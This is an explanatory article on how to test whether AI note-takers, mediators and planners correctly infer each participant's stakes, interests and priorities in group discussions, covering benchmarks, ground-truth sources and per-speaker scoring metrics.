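# Measuring whether AI correctly infers each participant's stakes in group dialogue

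## What is being inferred, and what counts as knowing the answer

Each participant in a group discussion has a *stake* in its outcome: something to gain or lose, which may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Software built on large language models (LLMs, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now summarises such discussions, mediates disputes and makes plans for groups. To do these jobs well for everyone, it must get each person's stake roughly right. Testing this means comparing the software's inference about each participant's stake with a separate record of what that participant had to gain or lose, and how much it mattered.

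In an invented example, three people at a dental practice are deciding whether to move the weekly late opening from Thursday to Friday. Tom, a dentist, wants the move because his squash club meets on Thursdays, and he talks for some time about that and about parking. Priya, the practice manager, thinks Friday evenings will fill more easily and goes through the bookings. Marta, the receptionist, speaks once: "Friday's okay, I think. I'd have to sort a couple of things out." Priya says that settles it. An AI note-taker then posts a summary saying that the team agreed on Friday, Tom gets his Thursdays back, Priya expects better bookings, and Marta is happy with the change.

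Marta is not happy with the change. She collects her son from his father on Friday evenings, under a custody arrangement that took a year to negotiate, and a late shift would put that arrangement at risk. On a private form the day before, she had rated keeping Fridays free at 9 out of 10. The summary reads well and is right about the decision, Tom and Priya, but it gets both the direction and the size of Marta's stake wrong, and she is the only one with a lot to lose. Her 13 words made up about 3 per cent of the 400-word conversation. This share of the words or turns is her *airtime*, which was low even though her stake was high.

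Note-takers of this sort are now ordinary office software. Microsoft's (2026) Teams update for the last quarter of 2026 lists agents that join chats, channels and meetings as "digital teammates", and AI meeting recaps that work without a saved transcript. A participant who thinks such a recap misrepresents her then has no transcript to check it against. Windows Latest's *Microsoft Teams' new controversial AI will listen to your meetings* (2026) quotes a company notice that the Teams assistant, Facilitator, can identify when participants "express uncertainty" and post an answer in the meeting chat. That feature is off by default, and Microsoft expects it to respond less than once per meeting.

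Researchers are also running experiments on AI facilitators, which steer discussions as they happen. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) put 138 three-person groups through a hiring exercise in which each member held different information, and its facilitator nudged members who had gone quiet. Alsobay et al. (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found that a facilitator got more people to share more information but didn't improve the final decision. Nudging quiet members relies on how much each person has spoken, which software can count, and involves no inference about what a quiet person stands to lose.

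### The task in symbols

A group dialogue has participants $i = 1, \dots, n$ and a transcript $T$, which lists the messages in order, each with its author, time and text. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses this format to test how well AI agents remember what people said in workplace channels. It includes each message's author because the same sentence can call for a different conclusion depending on who wrote it. The best memory system tested answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly, but the test kept only questions that a simpler retrieval program had already failed.

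Participant $i$'s stake $s_i$ gives every possible outcome $o$ a value $s_i(o)$, positive for a gain and negative for a loss, with the size showing how much it matters. Set staying on Thursday to zero and let the scale run from −10 to +10. For the move to Friday, Tom's stake might be +3, Priya's +2 and Marta's −9. A reader, human or machine, sees only the transcript and produces an estimate

$$\hat{s}_i = f(T, i).$$

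The note-taker's estimates would be something like +3, +2 and +1.

A tester cannot see $s_i$ either, so scoring compares $\hat{s}_i$ with a record $g_i$, the *ground truth*, which comes from a source other than the AI's reading. This record can be inaccurate. For example, if Marta suspects that Priya will see her form, she may write 4 instead of 9.

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same scheme to test AI agents that plan trips for groups. For each traveller, it keeps a hidden table of preferences, a table of what the agent believes about that traveller, and a table of what the traveller has agreed to after compromise. Marta's case needs that last table too. Her position, meaning what she says she will accept, was yes to Friday, and a system that mistakes her agreement for her stake makes the same error as the note-taker.

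Psychologists call the general ability to infer what other people want, believe and intend *theory of mind*. *CoMMET* (2026), one of many recent benchmarks of this ability, traces the idea to David Premack and Guy Woodruff in 1978. Researchers have often tested language models on it with very short stories. For example, a character leaves the room, someone moves her keys, and the model has to say where she will look for them. The story's writer knows the answer. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) reviews this work and reports that models may get high scores by using shortcuts, and that most of the tests cover only a single scene.

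Stakes have had less attention. In *Multi-Party Conversational Agents*, Sapkota, Shah and colleagues (2025) survey more than 70 papers on software for conversations among several people. They divide a participant's state of mind into emotion, engagement, personality and conversational intention (whether an utterance asks, states and so on). The list does not include what the participant stands to gain or lose. A system could correctly label Marta calm, mildly engaged and agreeable without knowing that her Fridays are at stake.

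### Right about the group, wrong about a person

Whether a system named the right decision is easy to verify, but a correct answer is weak evidence that it inferred each person's stakes correctly, because many different sets of stakes lead to the same group decision. By majority vote, Friday wins two to one if Marta's stake is −9 and three to none if it is +1, so a system can report the decision correctly whatever number it gives her. Her number does matter if the practice asks an AI planner to pick the day with the highest total. Friday's true total is −4, so late opening should stay on Thursday, but the note-taker's estimates total +6, so the planner would move it to Friday.

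*Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data* (Lim, Sato and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on real conversations. Forty-seven groups of three to five friends in Japan chose a restaurant over the messaging app LINE, and then had to eat there. The researchers compared GPT-5's reading of the chats with labels from experts on travel behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.95 for the restaurant the group chose and 0.82 for what each person thought of each restaurant. It scored 0.41 for how readily each person went along with others' suggestions and 0.38 for the reasons behind each person's views.

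The errors leaned toward agreement. In an analysis focused on the worst-scoring groups, GPT-5 classed as agreeable 96 per cent of the responses that experts had labelled moderate, much as happened with Marta's "okay, I think". The experts were also reading the chats as outsiders, so these figures measure agreement with a careful observer, not with what the friends would have said about themselves.

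A well-conducted conversation also doesn't show that a model has inferred what each participant wants. In *GroupTravelBench*, a judge model scored GPT-5.1 about 85 out of 100 for how it conducted the planning, and Qwen3.6-Max 57. Yet both had picked up 31 per cent of the simulated travellers' preferences, and Qwen's itineraries served the groups better. Summaries of group opinion can also represent some participants less well than others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions per question from people in the United States and asked each person whether their view differed from most people's. Every model's summaries were less representative of those who said it did. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that AI summaries of European Parliament debates could leave speakers out depending on when they spoke, their language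 and their party.

### Where the ground truth comes from

These tests get their ground truth from five sources. Researchers can privately survey participants about what they want and how much they want it; preferences obtained this way are called *elicited preferences*. In negotiation games, the experimenter gives each player a payoff table and pays them according to it, which creates an *induced value*. Strategy games such as Diplomacy leave a log of moves, which testers can compare with the players' messages. Human annotators can read a transcript and label each speaker, as Lim and colleagues' experts did. Finally, developers can simulate the whole group with language models whose preferences they set beforehand, as Cheng and colleagues do.

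These are far from interchangeable. A payoff table records a player's stake exactly, but the player acquired that stake only ten minutes ago. Annotators work from the same transcript as the AI, so if Marta hid her stake well, both will miss it and the AI's answer will be marked correct.

### The information ceiling

Did the note-taker read Marta badly, or was there nothing to read? "Sort a couple of things out" is a hint, but a thin one, since people say the same about moving a gym class. The best accuracy that any reader could reach from the transcript alone is the *information ceiling*. If readers choose among categories of stake and score a point for each correct choice, the ceiling for participant $i$ is

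$$C_i = \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{s}\, P(s_i = s \mid T)\Big].$$

For each transcript, the ideal reader picks the stake that is most probable given everything in it, and $C_i$ is how often that pick is right.

Suppose 100 receptionists say exactly what Marta said, in the same sort of meeting, and 30 of them have something serious to lose. The ideal reader answers "not much at stake" every time and scores 70 per cent. A system that gets the same score this way cannot improve by reading the dialogue better, but it is wrong about all 30 receptionists with something serious to lose, for whom a correct answer matters most.

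The ceiling can also differ between people in the same conversation. Tom's long speech is probably enough to identify his stake, but Marta's 13 words are not enough to identify hers. A lower score for the quiet participant therefore does not by itself prove that the system neglects quiet people.

Personality psychologists faced the same problem when they asked why some people are easier to judge than others. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* briefly describes David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, in which an accurate judgement requires the person to produce relevant cues and make them available, and the judge to detect those cues and use them correctly. Missing or irrelevant cues limit how accurate any judge can be, whereas failing to detect or use cues is the judge's error.

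How accurately people read someone seems to depend a good deal on the person being read. In *The Influence of Affective Empathy and Autism Spectrum Traits on Empathic Accuracy*, emotionally expressive people were clearly easier to read, while the reader's own empathy did not reliably predict accuracy on its own. *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities*, in which people judged a stranger from the opening of a negotiation role-play, warns that people who are hard to judge can make test items unsolvable because there are few or no cues.

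Nobody can compute $C_i$ for a real meeting, because that requires knowing the true probabilities. But testers can estimate a range for it by giving the same questions to other readers who have more skill, more information or less information.

The accuracy of skilled human readers gives a lower bound on how much can be inferred from a transcript. If a careful person gets 60 per cent, the ceiling is at least 60, and an AI that gets 55 has missed at least five points that it could have got from the transcript. When the human does badly too, the evidence may be missing or both may have overlooked it. People often do badly. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) used a method that the psychologist William Ickes developed, in which people watch a recording of their own interview and write down what they were thinking at particular moments, strangers guess those thoughts,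 and coders rate the match. Their 326 students averaged 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Passing thoughts are presumably harder to guess than a stake in the matter under discussion, but the low score is still a reason not to treat human readers as a gold standard.

The form of the evidence also matters. Hodges and Kezer describe a 2007 experiment by Hall and Schmid Mast in which people who read a transcript did worse than people who heard the audio, but better than people who watched without sound. The highest accuracy possible from a transcript may therefore be lower than from the meeting itself, although reading is also a harder task.

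Human readers disagree with each other, too. In *Do we need to answer that question?* (2026), outside annotators with only transcripts and a little context reconstructed the same dialogues quite differently, which is a reason to use a panel rather than a single expert. Software can also outperform human readers. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), a set of synthetic dialogues, human annotators scored 68.8 on questions that depended on a user's personal attributes, while GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 81.8.

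A reader who also sees private information provides an upper bound on accuracy. Such a reader could see Marta's form with the rating blanked out and try to infer the rating. If the answer is still wrong, the problem is probably with the question or the record, and a better reading of the transcript would not have helped. *FrankenReport* (2026) uses this approach for people's preferences among drafts of written reports. Its "oracle" predictor sees all the drafts and a profile that draws on the user's explicit reasons, and its accuracy is the upper bound for a live predictor. The live predictor came close to the oracle's accuracy within about five rounds of interaction. The bound holds only if the informed reader is competent, since a weak one can fail to use the extra information.

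A tester can set the floor for accuracy by using a reader who is given only the question under discussion and the participants' names and roles, such as a dentist called Tom, a practice manager called Priya and a receptionist called Marta. This reader may do much better than chance, because roles carry information. Hodges and Kezer found that students' guesses about interviewees, who were men from the Middle East, were more accurate when they were more stereotypical, although the researchers had expected stereotypes to mislead the students. Since the reader never sees the conversation, a system that only matches the reader's score has not shown that it inferred anything from what the participants said.

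Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, measured a floor of this sort and also looked for the missing evidence. Forty-six adults spent about an hour typing answers to an AI interviewer, then said what they would do in 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 scored 40.0 per cent when predicting their answers from the full interview and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Always guessing the other participants' most common answer scored 40.7 per cent.

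Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 453 of GPT-5's wrong predictions, with the answers available, and looked for any passage that should have led a careful reader to the correct answer. It found none in 85 per cent of cases. GPT-5 had missed the relevant passage in about 4 per cent, failed to connect scattered passages in another 4 per cent, and reasoned badly from the right passage in 7 per cent.

An auditor who knows the answer is prone to hindsight. This one found evidence behind 63 per cent of a sample of correct predictions, against 15 per cent of the wrong ones, so Su and colleagues ran a second audit with the answers withheld. It turned up relevant material for 52 per cent of the pairings of a person with a question. The option which that material favoured was the person's actual choice 35 per cent of the time, and the majority answer would have been right in 48 per cent of the same cases. An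 interview can be full of material that bears on a choice and still not separate the options. (A model from another developer largely agreed with the labels, but no human checked them.)

The 85 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for group dialogue. People in a meeting talk about the decision at issue, which ought to raise the ceiling, but they do so in front of colleagues who want something else, which may well lower it.

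Where the ceiling is low, the right output is often that the transcript does not settle the matter. *XToM* (2025) includes "Not given" among the possible answers to its questions about negotiators' high, medium and low priorities. A system that takes part in the conversation can also ask. The simulated travellers in *GroupTravelBench* do not volunteer their preferences; they speak only when the agent addresses them or when a proposal goes against something they feel strongly about. DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned 64 per cent of those preferences and no other model learned more than 31 per cent, a lead that Cheng and colleagues attribute to active questioning. Asking Marta what she would have to sort out might have produced a transcript with a higher ceiling.

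## Stated positions, underlying interests and how much each matters

The note-taker at the dental practice got Marta's position right, which was that Friday was okay. It missed her *interest*, the need or concern that gives someone a reason to take a position, which here was the custody arrangement. The note-taker would be right about all three people on a test of positions but wrong about Marta on a test of interests, so anyone building a test has to decide first which of the two to measure. That choice can change the result a great deal, as it did in the restaurant chats from Japan, where GPT-5 inferred the friends' views far more accurately than their reasons.

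The distinction between positions and interests comes from *Getting to Yes*, a 1981 book on negotiation by Roger Fisher and William Ury of the Harvard Negotiation Project. In their best-known example, two children quarrel over an orange and cut it in half. One eats the fruit from her half and throws away the peel, while the other uses the peel in a cake and throws away the fruit. The split was fair given their positions, since both had said they wanted the orange, but one child could have had all the fruit and the other all the peel. Someone who read a transcript of the quarrel could report both positions accurately and still recommend cutting the orange in half.

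### Four things a test can score

Interests are awkward to score directly, because people describe them in their own words and one concern shades into another. Testers usually look for something with a more definite answer. Suppose the options under discussion differ on several issues, such as cost and safety, and $x_k(o)$ is how well option $o$ does on issue $k$. If $w_{ik}$ is the weight that participant $i$ puts on that issue, a simple model of the participant's stake is

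$$s_i(o) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, x_k(o).$$

The model assumes that issues don't interact, which is sometimes false (an apology may be worth little without a refund). But it helps to separate four possible targets: a party's position on an option, its ranking of the issues, the weight it gives each issue, and the least it will accept.

Positions are the easiest to find because people usually state them. Anyone with the transcript can check whether Marta said yes, but finding out whether she meant it requires asking her privately.

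Inferring a participant's *priority ordering*, or ranking of the issues from most to least important, requires evidence that compares the issues. If Marta had complained about both parking and Fridays, a reader could not tell which mattered more to her unless she said so or gave up one to get the other. A tester can score the reader's answer against a ranking that Marta wrote down privately.

Weights are even harder to infer, because they depend on how much of one thing a person would give up for another. People seldom say this explicitly, so a system may rely on tone. The AI agents in *MIND* (2026), which negotiate travel plans, guess how much an issue matters to another agent on a scale from 1 to 10. Their instructions link "must" and "essential" to a 9 or 10, and "prefer" to between 1 and 4. Marta's "okay, I think" would presumably score near the bottom. Strong wording is some evidence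 of a strong need, but it also depends on how a person usually talks.

The *walk-away point*, the least a party will accept, is probably the hardest to read from a transcript. It depends on what the person gets if the talks fail, which Fisher and Ury call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and the group may never discuss that. Negotiators also have good reasons to hide or exaggerate their walk-away point. Asking privately helps, but the answer can depend on how the question is asked. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes a standard experiment in which people choose between a likely moderate prize and an unlikely large one, then put a cash value on each gamble separately. A person can choose the safer gamble and still put the higher value on the riskier one. Whether someone accepts or refuses a real offer is firmer evidence, although a single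 refusal shows only that the walk-away point is above that offer.

An experimenter who assigns the payoffs and sets a payment for failing to agree also knows each participant's walk-away point, at least in money. When participants act on their own preferences, the experimenter has to rely on what they report or choose.

### KODIS: 100 points over four issues

Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *KODIS*, recorded importance directly. Their 4,061 participants, from more than 75 countries, role-played an online dispute by text chat, in pairs. The buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball shirt for a terminally ill nephew and received one for a player he has never heard of. The seller's instructions say that the website never promised a particular player. Each has posted a nasty review of the other. (A participant who waited seven minutes without a match argued with GPT-4.)

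Before the chat, each participant divides 100 points among four issues. The buyer's issues are getting a refund, getting an apology, having the seller's review removed and keeping his own review up. Participants also write a sentence on why each issue matters to them. One wanted to keep a review up because "He's a crook and will defraud others". Keeping the review is the stated position, and the reason given is the underlying interest. Participants earn a bonus of up to $3, in proportion to the points they win in the settlement. If there is no deal, each side gets $0.70.

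With these payments, knowing how buyers rank the issues is not enough to predict whether they will take an offer. Suppose one buyer puts 40 points on the refund, 30 on removing the seller's review, 20 on the apology and 10 on keeping his own review, while another ranks the issues in the same order but gives them 91, 5, 3 and 1 points. Walking away pays 70 cents, so a buyer who cares only about the money should accept a deal worth more than about 23 points. If the seller offers everything except the refund, the first buyer would win 60 points, worth $1.80, and should accept. The second would win 9 points, worth 27 cents, and should walk away.

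The participants may have cared about more than the money. About 18 per cent of the disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5 per cent in CaSiNo, an earlier corpus of friendlier bargaining over camping supplies. Hale and colleagues link such failures to each side answering the other's anger with its own. Some people may therefore have turned down offers that paid more than leaving. If so, the payment rule gives the wrong walk-away point for them.

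The points also give a measure of how far two people's priorities differ. For a buyer's weights $\vec{X}_b$ and a seller's weights $\vec{X}_s$, the corpus defines *integrative potential*, the room for a deal that suits both, as

$$IP = 1 - \frac{\vec{X}_b \cdot \vec{X}_s}{\|\vec{X}_b\|\,\|\vec{X}_s\|}.$$

One of the children with the orange puts 100 points on fruit and none on peel, and the other does the reverse, which gives a value of 1. If both had wanted the fruit, the value would have been 0, even though their stated positions would have been the same.

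After the dispute, participants rank the issues again for themselves, then guess how their partner ranks them. The distance between that guess and the partner's real priorities measures how well the participant understood the partner. That score is a useful comparison for an AI that reads the same chat.

KODIS has weaknesses as a source of ground truth. It covers one role-played scenario with two parties, so it can't test whether a system overlooks a quiet third person. Participants can also game the scoring rule. A buyer who puts all 100 points on keeping his own review can concede everything else and still collect the full bonus, provided the seller signs. His points would then reflect what he thought he could win, which may differ from what mattered to him.

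### ProMediate: tracking agreement

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI mediator moves a group towards agreement. It uses six teaching cases from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, each with three to six parties played by Claude Sonnet 4. Every party starts with a ranked list of options on every topic. In a case about a hospital's drug policy, one character wants no compulsory consultations, would settle for voluntary ones, and has a rule marked "unacceptable". The character's profile also gives a reason, which is that compulsory consultation infringes on a doctor's autonomy. The profile therefore includes a position, an interest and something close to a walk-away point.

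The scoring uses little of this. For each utterance, GPT-4.1 records the speaker's attitude to every topic mentioned and keeps the previous attitude for the other topics. It then rates the agreement between each pair of parties from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, such as shared goals, acceptance of terms and a cooperative tone. The group's consensus is the average over all pairs.

Three students checked 200 of the extracted attitudes and judged 83.5 per cent correct, 11 per cent wrong and the rest doubtful. When they compared pairs of conversation snippets, their view of which showed more agreement matched the metric 91 per cent of the time. But they checked each attitude against what the character had said, so the 83.5 per cent measures accuracy about stated positions, not how often GPT-4.1 could have recovered the hidden profile.

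Liu and colleagues stayed close to the text partly because they had tried a matrix of preferences between fixed options, in which 0.7 might mean a fairly strong preference for option *a* over option *b*, and found no clear trend. This was partly because the parties kept inventing options and compromises that the matrix didn't include. Liu and colleagues also point out that what a speaker privately thinks can differ from the attitude others perceive.

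Among competitive parties, consensus rose by 6.8 percentage points with no mediator, 7.0 with a basic one and 10.7 with one that looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions and faulty reasoning. Among parties who avoided conflict, it rose more without a mediator (17.5 points) than with either mediator (14.3 and 13.3). These figures measure the group's movement toward agreement, which can happen because someone finds a solution that meets everyone's needs or because someone gives in. In the dental practice, consensus would have gone up when Marta said that Friday was okay.

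*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) improved the measurement of agreement. Its scorer rates a topic only at the turns that bear on it, and its ratings correlated at 0.82 with experts' over the course of a conversation, compared with 0.37 for ProMediate's scorer. Each simulated party also has 100 points spread over the topics and a fallback if talks fail. The mediator sees neither and has to infer both. The benchmark scores the mediator on when it intervenes and the consensus that follows, but doesn't require it to estimate the points. Adding that estimate would take little work, and it would show whether a mediator that raised consensus had understood the parties or had just pushed them to agree.

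### Swapped reasons and the new-option test

In another invented example, a parents' committee is discussing whether to move the school's pick-up point to the main road. The move would shorten the queues but use up the school's trip fund and put children beside fast traffic. Daniel and Aisha both oppose it. On a private form, both value the shorter queues at 4. Daniel weights the cost at 8 and the danger at 2, while Aisha weights the cost at 2 and the danger at 8. The plan is therefore worth 4 − 8 − 2 = −6 to each of them.

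An AI summary reports that both are against the plan, Daniel because of the traffic and Aisha because of the money. A position score gives it two out of two. So does a score for how much each person has to lose from the plan, because −6 is right for both. The mistake appears only when the tester asks about options that the committee never discussed:

| Option | Daniel | Aisha | Prediction for Daniel | Prediction for Aisha |
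|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan as discussed | −6, against | −6, against | −6, against | −6, against |
| The council pays, same traffic | +2, for | −4, against | −4, against | +2, for |
| The school pays, road closed at pick-up time | −4, against | +2, for | +2, for | −4, against |

Predictions based on the summary's reading are wrong for all four answers on the two new options. A mediator who relied on that reading would offer Daniel a road closure and Aisha a council grant, and both would still say no.

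To run this *new-option test*, the tester privately asks each participant about options that do not appear in the transcript, and asks the system to predict the answers. The competing readings must lead to different predictions about these options. A free pick-up point on a closed road would not work, because Daniel and Aisha would both support it under either reading. Graded options can also test the weights and the walk-away point. If the traffic is unchanged, Daniel should support the move when the school pays less than a quarter of the cost and oppose it when the school pays more. Under the swapped reading, he would oppose it regardless of how much the school pays.

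Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, used a similar design for single users. They gave one player hidden weights on eight features of flights, such as the airline and the price, and had the player describe the preferred flight to a partner. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is also the most expensive one probably wants it for the airline. Their model inferred the weights from such descriptions and used them to predict the player's choices in 1,000 new sets of flights. It was right 59.1 per cent of the time, 6.3 percentage points more than a version that considered only which flight the player had asked for. The wording gave information about the player's reasons beyond the choice itself.

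### Whether people know their own interests

A sceptic could say that "cost" and "safety" are the tester's words. Perhaps Daniel distrusts the treasurer, or dislikes change and cited the budget because it sounded respectable. He may not know his own reasons.

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied a consultation in which 1,376 people spread 100 points over six energy policies for a Dutch municipality, and 876 of them gave reasons. Four annotators drew up a list of 18 values from those reasons, and the analysis kept the five most common. Another team might well have drawn up a different list. The researchers could not have identified people's values from the points alone, because people could give a policy the same points for quite different reasons. Among the reasons for concentrating large-scale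 generation in a few places, for example, the annotators marked nature and landscape 269 times and cost-effectiveness 85 times.

A person's points and reasons can also conflict. Liscio and colleagues found that estimates of people's values improved when their method gave priority to the stated reasons in such conflicts. But human evaluators judged the improvement, so it doesn't show that the stated reasons were people's real ones. Liscio and colleagues also cite an argument by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong (2018) that behaviour alone isn't enough to work out both a person's preferences and how rational the person is, because an odd choice may come from an odd preference or from a mistake.

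The new-option test avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require anyone to agree on the name of an interest. If a system predicts that Daniel will support the move once the council pays, and he does, it has inferred something true about him whether the label is "cost" or "the school's money". If he distrusts the treasurer, he should react differently to a grant that goes through the treasurer than to one paid directly to the builders, and the tester can ask about both. Two accounts of his interest that predict the same reaction to every option anyone could offer are equally good for planning, though he may still object to being described by the wrong one.

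Someone with no settled view may make up an answer about a hypothetical option on the spot, so a real choice with consequences is better evidence where the tester can arrange one. Otherwise, the tester can ask some of the questions twice, a few days apart. If Daniel supports the council-funded version on Monday and opposes it on Friday, with nothing new in between, a system that gets his Friday answer wrong hasn't necessarily misread him.

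## Scoring accuracy speaker by speaker

To score a system, a tester compares its estimate of each participant's stake with a private record of that stake. The tester has to decide how to measure the error for each person and how to combine the results for the whole group. Either decision can change which of two systems looks better.

### Measuring the error for one person

The strictest measure for a priority ordering is *exact match*, which gives a point only if the whole order is right. Three issues have six possible orders, so a guesser is right 1 time in 6. If the orders are independent, the chance of guessing all three people's orders correctly is 1 in 216 (6 × 6 × 6). If the experimenter never gives two players the same order, a guesser who knows that rule has a 1 in 120 chance.

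Exact match gives no credit for a near miss. *Kendall's tau* does, because the tester takes every pair of issues and checks whether the system put the more important one first. With $m$ issues, $C$ pairs in the right order and $D$ in the wrong order,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and 0 on average for random guesses. With three issues there are only three pairs to compare, and half of all random guesses score at least 1/3, so one person's tau is weak evidence of accuracy.

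Chance levels vary a lot between measures. Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, trained models to rank a negotiator's priorities in CaSiNo, where two people divide up food, water and firewood. Random rankings were exactly right 16 per cent of the time and had the right top issue 32 per cent of the time. They scored 48 out of 100 on NDCG, which gives partial credit and puts the most weight on the top of the list. The best model scored 88 on NDCG and had the right top issue 83 per cent of the time, but its full ranking was right only 64 per cent of the time.

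The tester also needs a rule for ties, because scoring software may arbitrarily order two issues that a system rates as equally important. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) found that ranking scores can vary substantially with the tie-breaking rule. With tau, the tester can count a tied pair as neither right nor wrong.

For a rating, the natural measure is the absolute error, $|\hat{s}_i(o) - g_i(o)|$. The note-taker's estimate for Marta was +1 and her true stake was −9, an error of 10 points. For weights that add up to 100, half the sum of the absolute errors gives the number of points in the wrong place:

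$$E_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |\hat{w}_{ik} - w_{ik}|.$$

If a system predicts 91, 5, 3 and 1 for the KODIS buyer whose weights were 40, 30, 20 and 10, it ranks the issues perfectly but misplaces 51 of the 100 points. An uninformed guess of 25 points per issue would misplace only 20.

Sometimes the system has to list what a participant cares about. *Precision* is the share of the listed concerns that the participant really has, and *recall* is the share of the participant's concerns that appear in the list:

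$$P = \frac{\text{correct concerns listed}}{\text{all concerns listed}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct concerns listed}}{\text{all concerns the participant has}}.$$

If Priya has four concerns and the system lists three, two of them correctly, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/2. A system can raise its recall by listing everything anyone might care about, so testers report both, or combine them as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, here 0.57. The chance level depends on the number of possible concerns. Someone who picked three at random from 12 would average a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/4. (Dissent recall, the share of private dissenters whom a system identifies, applies the same idea to people instead of concerns.)

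### Confidence and "not enough evidence"

A system can also give a probability for each possible answer. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, did this for the six possible orderings in CaSiNo and used the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the probabilities and the truth:

$$B = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\theta}\big(p(\theta) - \mathbf{1}[\theta = \theta_{\text{true}}]\big)^2.$$

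Lower is better. Certainty in the right ordering scores 0, and certainty in a wrong one scores 0.333. A reader who has no idea can give each ordering a probability of 1/6, which scores 0.139. A reader who correctly works out that food comes first, but can't order water and firewood, can split the probability between two orderings and score 0.083. (Some researchers don't divide by the number of options, which makes "no idea" score 0.833, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

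High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good Brier score. One model that Cui and Lin trained on the correct answers picked the right ordering 45 per cent of the time, nearly three times the chance rate. But it was too confident when wrong, so its Brier score was 0.163, worse than if it had given every ordering equal probability. A model without that training was right only 13 per cent of the time and had the same Brier score.

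A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Cui and Lin's final small model had an average confidence of 72.5 per cent but was right 51.8 per cent of the time. It still beat the no-idea score, at 0.114.

Calibration also needs to be checked for each kind of speaker. Suppose a system is 70 per cent confident about everyone, but is right 90 per cent of the time about talkative people and 50 per cent of the time about quiet ones. With equal numbers of each, it will look perfectly calibrated overall, but a mediator who relies on its confidence will trust it too much about the quiet people.

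When the system must give a single answer, the tester can allow "not enough evidence" and score it as 0, with 1 for a right answer and $-c$ for a wrong one. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. With six orderings and a penalty of 1/5, blind guessing scores 0 on average. A penalty of 1 means the system should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure, which is sensible if it could ask the participant instead.

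Abstaining is still a mistake when careful readers can find the answer in the transcript. The tester should also report how many questions the system answered about each person. A system that answers only one of four questions about a quiet participant, and gets it right, is 100 per cent accurate on the questions it answered, but it hasn't identified the rest of her stake.

When Chawla and colleagues compared their model with a human expert, they let the expert give several rankings if she was unsure, then scored one at random. If she gave two rankings and one was right, she therefore got half a point on average. On 100 dialogues, she scored 75 per cent and the model scored 66 per cent. In many of the dialogues that she or the model got wrong, an accurate prediction wasn't feasible, for instance because the early messages were small talk.

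### Comparing people on different scales

People use rating scales differently. Masthoff, in *Group modeling*, gives the example of Pete, who is always negative, and Tim, who likes everything. A 7 from Pete may be higher praise than a 9 from Tim. Payoff tables cause the same trouble when one player can win 100 points and another 1,000. An error of 50 points is half the first player's range but only a twentieth of the second's. Before comparing accuracy between people, the tester should therefore *normalise* the errors, for instance by dividing each one by the person's own range:

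$$e_i(o) = \frac{|\hat{s}_i(o) - g_i(o)|}{\max_{o'} g_i(o') - \min_{o'} g_i(o')}.$$

But rescaling the stakes themselves to a common range removes the difference in how much each person has at stake. If the tester rescales each person's values for the two evenings to run from 0 to 1, Tom (+3 for Friday) and Marta (−9 for Friday) seem to have equally strong but opposite preferences, so a planner choosing an evening needs the original numbers.

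Rankings don't show how much one participant has at stake compared with another. Tom ranks Friday first and Marta ranks Thursday first, but their rankings don't show that her stake is three times his. Dividing 100 points between issues has the same problem, because someone who barely cares about the outcome gets the same 100 points as someone who is desperate.

To test whether a system can identify who has more at stake, the tester needs a common scale, such as money in a game or hours of leave that people would give up, although a dollar or an hour may be worth more to one person than to another. The tester can then score how often the system correctly identifies which participant in each pair has more at stake. Random guessing would be right half the time.

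### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose A, B and C speak 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the words in a meeting. The system gets 9 of 10 items right about A, 5 of 6 about B and 1 of 4 about C. For each person $i$, let $r_i$ be the number of items right, $n_i$ the number of items and $a_i$ the airtime. Let $N$ be the number of people.

| Score | Formula | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
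| Pooled | $\sum_i r_i \big/ \sum_i n_i$ | 75% | How likely a randomly chosen item is to be right |
| Equal-weight mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i/n_i$ | about 66% | How well the system reads a randomly chosen participant |
| Airtime-weighted mean | $\sum_i a_i\, r_i/n_i$ | about 82% | How well it reads the speaker of a randomly chosen word |
| Worst-speaker | $\min_i\, r_i/n_i$ | 25% | How well it reads the person it reads least well |

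A second system might get 7 of 10 right about A, 4 of 6 about B and 3 of 4 about C. Its pooled score is 70 per cent and its airtime-weighted mean is about the same, both lower than the first system's. But its equal-weight mean, about 71 per cent, and its worst-speaker score, 67 per cent, are both higher. Someone choosing a mediator for a small group should probably prefer the second system, because the first is close to useless for C.

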